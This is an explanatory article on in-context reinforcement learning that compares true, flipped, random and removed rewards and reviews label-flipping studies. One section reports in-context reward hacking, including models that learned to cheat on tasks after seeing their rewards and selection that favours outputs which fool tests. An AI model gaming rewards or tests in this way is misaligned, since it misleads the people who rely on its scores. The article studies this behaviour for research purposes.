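# Flipped and randomized rewards as tests of whether language models learn from reward in context

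## Rewards in the prompt and the question they raise

A language model does in-context reinforcement learning when it improves at a task over repeated attempts while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A program pastes the model's earlier attempts into the prompt, writes a reward beside each one and asks for another try, which is often better. Researchers disagree about why. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the models learn by reinforcement from the rewards in the prompt. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models improve nearly as much when the rewards are wrong.

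### How a fixed model gets better

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. Examples in the prompt have an especially strong influence on its behaviour. If a prompt contains twenty bank customers' questions, each followed by its correct category, the model will usually sort a twenty-first question in the same way. In-context learning is this change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights fixed. Ordinarily a person supplies the correct answers. In in-context reinforcement learning, the examples are instead the model's own attempts, some of them bad, and the reward is the only outside information on how good each one was.

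Here is an invented prompt of this kind, for a small programming task:

```
Task: write second_largest(xs). It returns the second-largest
distinct number in the list xs, or None if there isn't one.
Earlier attempts follow, each with the share of tests it passed.

Trajectory: def second_largest(xs): return sorted(xs)[-2]
Reward: 0.6

Trajectory: def second_largest(xs): return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
Reward: 0.8

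Trajectory: def second_largest(xs): return sorted(xs)[1]
Reward: 0.1

Write the function again. Return only code.
```

Suppose that these rewards come from ten tests. The 0.6 program fails when the largest number appears twice or when the list has no second number to return. The 0.8 program removes duplicates first, which fixes the first fault, but it crashes on a list with only one distinct number. The 0.1 program returns the second-smallest number and passes one test by luck. A correct fourth attempt would keep the `set` and add a check for lists with fewer than two distinct numbers.

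An episode is one attempt, from prompt to reward. The trajectory is what the model did in the episode. Here it is a program, and in a sorting task like the bank example it is a single label. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that several of these studies use, it is a long series of actions and observations. The reward field is the text that states a trajectory's reward. The memory is all the past trajectories in the prompt, with or without their rewards. In the simplest design, it grows by one entry per episode.

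Experimenters fill in this template in different ways, and the differences matter. Kwon and colleagues take the reward for a program from its unit tests, as in the example. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number with a sentence on whether the model's label was correct. In a number puzzle, one of Song and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4.1 scores its own steps from 0 to 3 and then gets those scores back as rewards, with no outside judge. The instructions around the memory vary too. In their ScienceWorld prompt, Kwon and colleagues tell the model to imitate the episodes with higher returns, while Song and colleagues alternate between asking for a response unlike every earlier one and asking for the best response that the high-reward ones suggest. Such instructions could change the results by themselves, whatever the rewards are.

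The term "in-context reinforcement learning" covers more than one procedure. Kwon and colleagues call it direct when the prompt's only record of the past is raw attempts and their rewards. Other systems have the model write a summary first. Reflexion, a well-known method from 2023, turns each failed attempt into a few sentences of self-criticism and adds them to the prompt. Some authors also call this in-context reinforcement learning, but any improvement might come from the written criticism rather than the rewards, so the direct form is a clearer test of whether models learn from reward.

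### What reinforcement learning would require

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely, and behaviour that earned a low one becomes less likely. In its usual form an algorithm brings this about by changing the weights after each round of attempts, so as to raise the expected reward. A model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions. Researchers write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In the in-context version the model samples its action in episode $t$ as

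$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, C_t),$$

where $q$ is the task and $C_t$ is the memory, the trajectories and rewards of episodes $1$ to $t-1$. For a coding task the action is the whole program. In ScienceWorld the model picks one action at a time and also sees the current state of the simulation.

The symbol $\theta$ has no subscript $t$ because the weights never change. So if the policy improves from one episode to the next, the cause must be in $C_t$. But $C_t$ contains attempts as well as rewards, and the equation holds whichever of the two causes the improvement.

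The word "reinforcement" is accurate only if the rewards themselves shift the model's probabilities in the right direction. If only the 0.8 in the prompt above were changed to a low reward, a reinforcement learner should become less likely to write programs that use `set`. The crudest sign to look for is a change in replay, where the model reproduces a trajectory already in its memory. It should replay a trajectory more often when the reward is high than when it is low. Learning involves more than replay, though, since a good learner given this example would fix the 0.8 program rather than copy it.

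Older work on small networks gives one reason to expect real reinforcement learning here. Researchers trained these networks from scratch on many reinforcement learning problems. Song and colleagues recount that the networks then improved on new bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) in which the best options were the reverse of those in training. Memorised answers can't explain that, so the networks seem to have picked up a learning procedure that runs on the contents of the prompt. The inference is much weaker for an off-the-shelf language model. Nobody deliberately trained it on reward histories in this way, and its training has already given it a great deal of information about programs, bank queries and school science, which gives it other ways to improve.

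### Four explanations for the same improvement

The explanation that gives the field its name is that the model uses the rewards in its prompt. In the example, it would compare 0.6 with 0.8, infer from the programs' only difference, a `set`, that handling duplicates affects the test score, and then search for the cause of the missing 0.2.

Alternatively, the model may be imitating the three short programs in front of it when it writes a fourth. If it copied one of the three at random, it would score 0.5 on average, the same as the programs in its memory, and would not improve however many episodes it ran. Imitation raises the score only if the model tends to copy the better attempts. It could judge which those are from the code alone, since anyone who knows Python can see, without the 0.1 beside it, that `sorted(xs)[1]` returns the wrong number. A model that chooses what to copy in this way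 will improve even with the reward field blank.

A third possibility is that the attempts only help the model identify a task it already learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. This is called task recognition, as opposed to task learning, which means picking up a new rule that connects inputs to outputs. The three programs clearly show what sort of answer is needed, and the model has surely encountered this problem before. Monea and colleagues consider a version of this possibility, which they call the "domain effect", in which examples from the right domain can help simply by being in the prompt. If so, the quality of the attempts may hardly matter, and their rewards may matter even less.

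Finally, the improvement may come from code outside the model. In selection by reward, such code uses rewards to decide which episodes enter the prompt. If it deletes the 0.1 program from the example, the memory's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and even a model that copies blindly does better. Monea and colleagues' most successful methods discard every episode in which the model chose a wrong label, and one variant shows the model a random subset of the rest. With that variant, Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, went from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy on a set of bank queries with 77 categories, without seeing an annotated answer. But every reward left in the prompt is positive, so the model has no differing rewards to compare. Monea and colleagues attribute the success to exploration and filtering combined with ordinary in-context learning.

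They also insist that the procedure differs from ordinary in-context learning, since the model has to produce the correct labels itself before any filter can keep them. That's fair, and much of the trouble in this literature comes from ambiguity about what is learning from reward. The model and filter together plainly do, but whether the model itself does is a separate question, which is harder to answer when the filter works well.

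These explanations don't exclude one another. A model might mostly imitate and make a little use of the rewards, so the useful question is how much it does of each.

### Why a rising curve doesn't settle it

Studies in this area usually plot reward against episode number and find that reward rises. All four explanations predict this. A model that learns from the rewards improves because it has more scored attempts to compare. A model that imitates the attempts it judges to be good improves because it has more to choose from. A model that only needs reminding of the task improves because the reminder gets stronger, at least for a while. If a filter decides which attempts stay in memory, the model improves because a smaller share of them are bad.

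Song and colleagues describe their case as a duck test, meaning that the process looks like reinforcement learning in enough ways that it probably is reinforcement learning. Two of the resemblances they list are that performance improves as the context grows and that it drops when the model sees only its three latest episodes. Imitation and reminding would produce both effects just as well. The paper also lists a drop in performance when the reward is absent, which is a different kind of evidence because it comes from changing the reward.

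Many plots show a running maximum, the best result so far, which can't go down and would rise even if the model learned nothing. On Song and colleagues' number puzzle, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of problems with a single plain try. Using a perfect checker to pick the best of repeated independent tries raised this to 49%. With memory the figure was as high as 90%, so memory added a lot beyond luck. The fair comparison is with a no-memory baseline, the model's performance with no past attempts in the prompt, measured in the same way. A gap above that baseline shows that the memory helps, but not which part of it helps.

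To test whether a model learns from the rewards in its prompt, an experimenter has to change the rewards and leave the attempts as they are, for instance by swapping high and low rewards or replacing them with random numbers.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters most immediately to people who build agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), because they have to decide what an agent should remember. If models learn from the rewards in their prompts, the program that scored 0.1 is worth keeping in memory as a warning. But if they mostly imitate the examples they see, keeping it encourages them to repeat the mistake, and the low score beside it won't help much. Kwon and colleagues conclude from their results that accumulated failures may lead agents to repeat them instead of exploring as designers hope, and that effort spent designing rewards might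 be better spent choosing examples.

The answer also bears on reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the job that the score stands for. Most work on it concerns training, but in-context reward hacking needs no change to the weights. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), crediting Pan and colleagues (2024), describes it as a result of a model's repeated self-improvement when the feedback is vague or noisy. Usage of the term also varies. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, reserves it for loops in which one model both writes and judges the answers, while another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), explicitly connects hacking after training with in-context reinforcement learning. In an early demonstration, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their rewards on tasks they could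 win only by cheating. Some models that almost never cheated on a first try did so in most runs after a few rounds. The models were also asked to write reflections between attempts, though, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the numerical reward.

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that a correct program would fail both. Models then revised their code over several turns, with one failing test as feedback each time. All six models got worse, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude kept getting worse turn after turn, although it improved steadily on the full problem set with the tests intact. So models do act on this kind of feedback, even when it makes their code worse. But a failing test with its expected output is close to an instruction about what to write. A reward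 of 0.6 contains far less information, so models that act on failing tests won't necessarily act on rewards.

Reward hacking can occur even when the model does not read rewards. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper without new experiments on models, argues that merely keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its scorer's mistakes. A memory that selects programs by reward would admit one that fools the tests, and a model that imitates stored programs would then copy it. It is less clear how often selection causes this kind of harm in practice. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents work against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. For the agent Codex, the gap between visible and hidden scores was widest under a search method that always kept the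 best-scoring version so far. Another agent, OpenCode, did comparatively well on the hidden tests under the same method.

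## What flipping, randomizing or removing a reward can show

The ranking of the rewards in a prompt shows which attempts were better, and their level shows how well the attempts went overall. Flipping, randomizing and removing the rewards change this information in different ways, and a model might react to some of these changes but not others.

### The changes, one by one

Suppose that a model has written three programs, which pass 20%, 50% and 100% of their tests. The prompt could then contain any of these:

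| Reward field | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Flipped | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Random (one possible draw) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Permuted (one possible deal) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | no field | no field | no field |

Flipping mirrors each reward $r$ on its scale:

$$r' = r_{\max} - r + r_{\min},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. For pass rates this is just $1 - r$. The gap between any two attempts keeps its size and changes its sign, so flipping is a drastic change only if the attempts have very different rewards. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, and a sensible reader would hardly act on either list. If all three programs pass every test, flipping turns three 1.0s into three 0.0s. There is no order to reverse, but the level goes from complete success to complete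 failure. This matters in practice because several programs by one model for one easy problem may well get the same score. An experiment full of such problems can't say much about whether the model uses the order of the rewards.

Flipping also requires a careful choice of minimum and maximum reward. ScienceWorld scores normally run from 0 to 100, but a disastrous action can bring a penalty of −100. With $r_{\min} = 0$, a score of 70 flips to 30, but the penalty flips to 200, above the maximum of 100. With $r_{\min} = -100$, the score of 70 flips to −70.

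Kwon and colleagues draw each random reward from the rewards that the attempts actually earned, so that the prompt still looks normal. The draws don't depend on the attempts, so on average they carry no information about quality, but in a short list they can resemble the true rewards by chance. Permuting is a stricter version that reassigns the same rewards among the attempts. Three different rewards can be assigned in six ways, one of which restores the true list and another of which reverses it completely, so the experimenter has to average over many permutations. Permuting doesn't change the overall level of reward. The prompt still correctly shows that one program in three passed everything, and a model that understands code might work out which one.

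Setting every reward to zero differs from removing the rewards. On this scale, zero means that a program failed every test, so setting all three rewards to zero falsely labels even program C a complete failure. A model that learned from reward would abandon all three programs. Removing the reward field gives the model no information about success, but it changes the form of the prompt, so the instructions should change too. Telling a model to imitate the episodes with higher returns makes little sense when the prompt lists no returns, and a drop in performance might come from that mismatch.

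Experiments can also change only some of the rewards. Kwon and colleagues flip the reward of only one of the ten programs in a memory, to see whether the model then treats that program differently. Monea and colleagues invert 10% of the rewards in one condition to simulate mistakes in human feedback. Rewording a reward, or telling the model that low numbers are good, is a different sort of test because the information stays true.

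### What each explanation predicts

The table below gives the predictions of four explanations for improvement: reading the reward, imitation of good attempts, task recognition and selection by outside code. "Gain" means the model's improvement over the no-memory baseline with true rewards. Every row uses the same attempts except the last, where the changed rewards also determine what enters the memory.

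| Explanation | Flipped | Random or permuted | Zero | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the rewards | Gain disappears or becomes a loss | Gain disappears | Gain disappears; the model avoids all the attempts shown | Gain disappears |
| The model imitates attempts that it judges to be good | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |
| The attempts remind the model of a known task | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |
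| Outside code selects attempts by their true rewards | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |
| Outside code selects attempts by the changed rewards | The code keeps the worst attempts | Selection stops helping | A filter for positive rewards keeps nothing | The code has nothing to select by |

In the example, a model that copies the program labeled with the highest reward scores 1.0 with true rewards and 0.2 with flipped ones. With permuted rewards, it copies each program equally often and averages about 0.57. A model that ignores the rewards and picks the best program by reading the code scores 1.0 in all three cases.

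Three of the rows are identical, so changing the rewards can't distinguish between those explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the attempts, for example by replacing them with attempts at another task.

The top row describes a model that improves only by using rewards, but a real model may improve in several ways at once. Kwon and colleagues argue that if the models were doing reinforcement learning, flipped rewards should bring performance down to the no-memory baseline or below it. That is a fair test for a model that uses only rewards, but a model that improves mostly through imitation and slightly through rewards would stay well above the baseline. Staying above it therefore shows that rewards are not the only source of the gain, though they could still be one source.

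A drop in performance under flipped rewards is firmer evidence, since it shows that the reward field affects what the model does. But it doesn't show that accurate rewards help, because misleading rewards could hurt a model that gets no benefit from correct ones. Showing a benefit requires better performance with true rewards than with the reward field removed.

### How much of the gain survives

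A convenient summary is the retained share, the part of the gain that survives a change to the rewards:

$$S = \frac{\text{changed} - \text{baseline}}{\text{true} - \text{baseline}}.$$

Suppose a model passes 40% of tests with no memory, 60% with true rewards and 55% with flipped ones. True rewards add 20 points and flipped rewards add 15, so the retained share is 15/20, or 75%. A share of 100% means the change made no difference, 0% means it removed the whole gain, and a negative share means the model did worse than with no memory.

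The missing 25% in this example may not all be the reward's contribution to learning, because flipping removes correct information and also adds false information, and both may hurt. If the same model passed 58% of tests with the rewards removed, two of the five lost points would come from the missing information and three from the false information.

The retained share is unreliable when the true gain is small, because the gain is the denominator. Suppose that each of the three scores has an independent standard error $\sigma$, and call the true gain $D$. The standard error of the share is then roughly

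$$\frac{\sigma}{D}\sqrt{1 + S^2 + (1-S)^2}.$$

A retained share of 75% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points if each score has an error of 2 points and the gain with true rewards is 20 points, as above. If that gain is only 2 points, the standard error rises to about 127 percentage points, and the measured share could be almost anything. Small gains can also produce a misleadingly large share. If the measured gain is half a point with true rewards and one point with flipped rewards, the retained share is 200%.

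It is safer to report the scores themselves, with a confidence interval for the difference between true and changed rewards. Kwon and colleagues do this for random and removed rewards, pairing the scores task by task. They also sort tasks into categories, counting a task as reward-sensitive if true rewards score higher than the baseline, random rewards and flipped rewards. Sorting avoids dividing by a small number, but it ignores the size of the differences, and tasks can qualify by chance. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still score higher than both random and flipped rewards in at least a third of the tasks where they beat the baseline.

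### Selection by reward can look like reading it

When a filter keeps only successful episodes, as in Monea and colleagues' best methods, every episode in the prompt has the same reward. Deleting those rewards would probably change little, since the model could still copy the examples. An experimenter can test whether the filter or the model is using the reward by independently varying which episodes are kept and which rewards the prompt shows. The memory holds either the best attempts or a random selection of attempts, and in each case the prompt shows either true or random rewards. If keeping the best attempts raises the score whichever rewards the prompt shows, the filter is contributing to the improvement. If true rewards raise the score when the selection is held constant, the model is using them.

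Selection can also happen after the experiment. If an experimenter shows the model random rewards but plots its best attempt so far, the plot still depends on the true rewards, because they are needed to identify the best attempt. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of random rewards in weight training, calculate how much information such a choice can add. Picking one of $N$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is three bits for eight candidates. Even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a useless one.

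### Growing and fixed memories

When each new attempt is added to memory, changing the rewards soon changes the attempts as well. Two runs might begin with the same program, which earned 0.8, but one prompt shows 0.8 and the other shows 0.2. If the model reacts to the reward at all, it writes a different second program in each run. By the tenth episode, the two memories contain different attempts as well as different rewards, and either could cause a gap in performance.

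The indirect effect of flipped rewards can hurt or help performance. A model that follows them may copy its bad programs, store the copies and become steadily worse. It may also abandon a decent program because of the false low score, try something new and find a better one. If flipped rewards hurt on some tasks and help on others, an average over many tasks could hide a strong reaction to them.

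A fixed memory prevents this. Kwon and colleagues first run the model without memory to collect five attempts at each task. They then put the same five in every prompt and change only the reward field. They average the results over five new answers per task and three repetitions of the whole procedure. Any consistent difference between conditions must come from the rewards.

But a fixed memory captures only one step of learning. Small advantages can build up over many episodes, and a model may need a few rounds of exploration before it has anything worth rewarding. A growing memory is also closer to what an agent's designer would build. Kwon and colleagues therefore run both, with up to 50 episodes for the programming tasks. If an effect appears only with a growing memory, it's probably because the rewards changed which attempts the model made later.

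### When the model can tell that the reward is wrong

Flipping makes the rewards false but keeps all their information, since flipping them again recovers the original numbers. Mao and colleagues point out the same thing about training a model's weights, where a reward given only to wrong answers still depends on which answers are right, unlike a reward assigned by coin toss.

Suppose a model that is good at judging programs is asked to write one that returns the second-largest number in a list. Its prompt shows a score of 0.9 beside a program that returns the second-smallest number and 0.2 beside one that is nearly right. The model might treat the scores as faulty and rely on the code, or it might treat the scale as reversed. Either way, its performance would barely change, just as if it had never processed the scores.

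A model may be able to interpret rewards even when flipping them has no effect. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, writing that the model may be unable to interpret the rewards, or may interpret them and still follow its own preference about what to imitate. In the first case, a clearer wording than a bare number might help. In the second, rewards could still matter a great deal on tasks where the model has no such preference.

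Random rewards only partly avoid the difficulty. They carry no information about the quality of the attempts, but a capable model can still notice a high score beside an obviously broken program. Removing the rewards avoids this contradiction but leaves another ambiguity, because a model that judges the attempts correctly has little use for accurate rewards, even if it can read them. Tasks are more informative when the attempts, unlike programs, contain no evidence of their own quality. In an arbitrary choice between two buttons with unknown payoffs, for example, only the reward can show which choice was better.

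### Random rewards in weight training

Random rewards can also improve performance when researchers use them to train a model's weights. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Others suspect that Qwen's earlier training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review that treats the question as open, reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from partial versions. Mao and colleagues reduce that risk by generating new arithmetic problems. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages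 of its development, using a coin flip to set the reward for each answer. For the version from the end of pretraining, coin flips added 4.3 points on average and correct rewards added 79.5. For a slightly later version, which had begun training on a more selective mix of texts, coin flips added 26.8 points on average, largely because four of the eight runs succeeded. At most later stages, the gain was much smaller or negative. Mao and colleagues conclude that improvement without informative rewards depends on what the starting model is already close to being able to do.

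This makes it more believable that a model could improve with meaningless rewards in its prompt, but it doesn't show that the two effects have the same cause. In weight training, the algorithm makes an answer more or less likely depending on the random reward, and some of these changes happen to help. In a prompt, the reward is only text and may have no effect on the model's answers. Correct rewards still mattered in the training results, where they raised the score of the OLMo-2 version from the end of pretraining by about 75 points more than random rewards did.

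## Label flipping in ordinary in-context learning

Tests that flip rewards grew out of earlier tests that changed the answers in a prompt's solved examples. If a model learns how to label film reviews from examples marked "positive" or "negative", wrong labels should make its answers less accurate. The first large study found that wrong labels reduced accuracy only slightly. Later studies found bigger effects, especially with larger models and longer prompts, and some models can learn to give the opposite of the right answer.

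### Random labels that cost little

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues put sixteen examples in each prompt and compared correct labels with labels picked at random from the possible answers. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models usually still did better than with no examples.

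Random labels are a mild test because, with two possible answers, about half of them are right. Min and colleagues therefore also tried making every label wrong. MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to learn from examples, kept 92% of its gain from examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice. In classification, its performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

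If the examples weren't teaching a rule for choosing labels, they must have helped in some other way. Min and colleagues point to the label space (the set of possible answers), the distribution of the inputs (the kind of text the task involves) and the format of paired inputs and labels. They tested each by removing it:

- When random English words replaced the labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points. This was with the usual method, in which the model predicts a label from the input. Min and colleagues also used an indirect method that asks how probable the input would be after each label. There the loss was at most 2 points, presumably because the model no longer has to produce the label.
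- When sentences from unrelated text replaced the inputs, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- When the prompt listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

Examples can help through their format alone. In classification, MetaICL kept 95% of its gain when the examples were random sentences paired with random labels. A reward field might likewise help just by making the prompt look like a record of scored attempts. This is another reason to compare true rewards with random rewards as well as with no rewards.

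Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, the models they tested don't learn new tasks from a prompt. The models instead rely on a relation they learned in pretraining, which is task recognition in the terms used earlier.

### Where correct labels matter

An average over many datasets can conceal large differences between them. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets, using accuracy as the score. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was as much as 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones. To put a number on the effect, they varied the share of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy, $y$:

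$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

They call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. Its average over the datasets was as high as 0.309, so going from all wrong to all correct labels adds about 31 points. For individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

Their other measure divides the loss from random labels by the gain from correct ones:

$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

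This is one minus the retained share, so it is just as unreliable when the gain is small. Yoo and colleagues also restrict it to values between 0 and 1. The upper limit hides cases in which random labels are worse than no examples.

The tasks where labels seemed not to matter were mostly ones the models could barely do. If a model is already guessing, wrong labels can't make it much less accurate, and neither can wrong rewards. Sensitivity to labels was also lower when the prompt described the task in detail and higher when it contained more examples.

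Wrong labels can change how often each label appears. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, flipping the labels marks most of them as hateful, and a model that copies the most common label will change its answers without having learned any rule. Yoo and colleagues checked for this effect by balancing the labels in the unbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell, but it still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and 0.308 for GPT-J.

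A real effect can also leave accuracy unchanged, because a model whose probability for the right label falls from 95% to 60% still gives the right answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probabilities, at every number of examples up to the most that would fit in the prompt. They used models from the LLaMA and Falcon families on nine tasks. Wherever a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. LLaMA-2-70B, their most capable model, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

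Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed this because they mostly used smaller models, stopped at sixteen examples and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing. That explanation is persuasive, but the original result still holds for how often the models gave the right answer, which is what Min and colleagues measured. Most reward experiments also score the final product, such as a program or a finished science task, so they too could miss a modest shift in probabilities.

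### Teaching the opposite rule

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, still follow a rule, the opposite of the usual one. If every favourable review in the prompt is labeled "negative", a model that learns from the examples should call the next favourable review negative too. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this on six two-label tasks, usually with sixteen examples per label. They marked the answers by the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples should score below 50%.

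The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. A complete reversal would have taken it to 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped rule on most but not all questions. Smaller models' accuracy changed little, often staying at or above 50%. The largest GPT-3 model dropped only to about chance, as if the examples had weakened the usual rule without replacing it with the opposite one.

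Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining appears with scale. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, behaves like the smaller models. Wei and colleagues class it as "small" for that reason, which makes their claim partly circular.

They also replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning in the task, so the model had to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of input. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

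Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. With labels like "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens both the learning of new mappings and the reliance on old meanings, but strengthens the reliance on old meanings more. This may depend on the kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002, from a family of instruction-tuned models, followed flipped labels readily.

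Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that large models override their priors. In their experiments, flipped examples changed the predictions, and accuracy under the flipped rule rose well above chance. But the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once there were enough examples. The models learned either assignment of the arbitrary labels A and B equally easily, more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones.

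This disagreement is partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues say a model has overridden its prior once it answers mostly by the flipped rule. Kossen and colleagues also expect it to become as certain of that rule as it would be of the ordinary one. Some models meet the first standard but generally not the second.

The order of the examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through some prompts, and from flipped to ordinary in others. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models' predictions favoured the rule in the most recent ones. In a growing memory of scored attempts, the latest attempts may likewise influence the model more than earlier ones.

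### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offer an explanation for why small models lose so little from wrong labels. They define task recognition by what the prediction depends on. Suppose that the prompt contains inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the model has to label a new input $x$. If it only recognizes the task, then

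$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

In task recognition, the prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired, whereas task learning depends on the pairing. The same distinction applies to rewards, because permuting them changes only the pairing.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all descriptions of the task. Because a number can carry a meaning from pretraining ("0" is associated with negative), they reassigned the symbols for each prompt. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of many sizes on 16 datasets.

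Recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters already scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labeled examples. Learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. These results fit the small losses that Min and colleagues found, since a small model that can only recognize the task will do just as well without correct labels.

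Pan and colleagues acknowledge that success with abstract labels might still come partly from recognizing the task. A model that sees 0 beside bad reviews and 1 beside good ones may identify the familiar sentiment task and learn only the new names for its labels. Recognition is a less plausible explanation for a result from Kossen and colleagues. They gave models private messages between two of their paper's authors and asked which of the two had written each one. No model could have learned the pair's writing styles in pretraining, yet nearly all of the models did better than chance.

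Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger. So two models of the same size could react quite differently to changed labels, and perhaps to changed rewards, because of differences in their pretraining.

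### Newer models and longer prompts

These studies used old models and short prompts. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) studied prompts with hundreds of examples, and later papers credit it with showing that such prompts can overcome biases from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a task from that paper, in which the examples flip the labels of financial news. The model learned the flipped labels, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues observed may therefore partly reflect the limited length of their prompts.

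Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about small models. He gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, up to eight flipped examples on eight tasks, and he reports that they overrode the usual meanings exactly 0% of the time. But even a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero, because his measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which are always different.

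His accuracy figures are more informative. These are for short film reviews, marked by the true labels:

| Model | Correct labels, 8 examples | Flipped, 1 example | Flipped, 4 examples | Flipped, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
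| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time, so a model of this size can follow flipped labels. Its instruction-tuned version followed them less, as Flan-PaLM did. Size alone predicts little here, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model resisted flipped labels more than either the smaller or the larger one. Accuracy was still falling at eight examples in every row, so we can't tell from these figures where it would have stopped.

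On tasks with more than two labels, flipped examples can stop a model from giving the true label without teaching it the flipped one. Krishna Kumar rotated four labels for news stories, so that world news became sports, sports became business and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the rotated one 20.8% and neither 35.3%.

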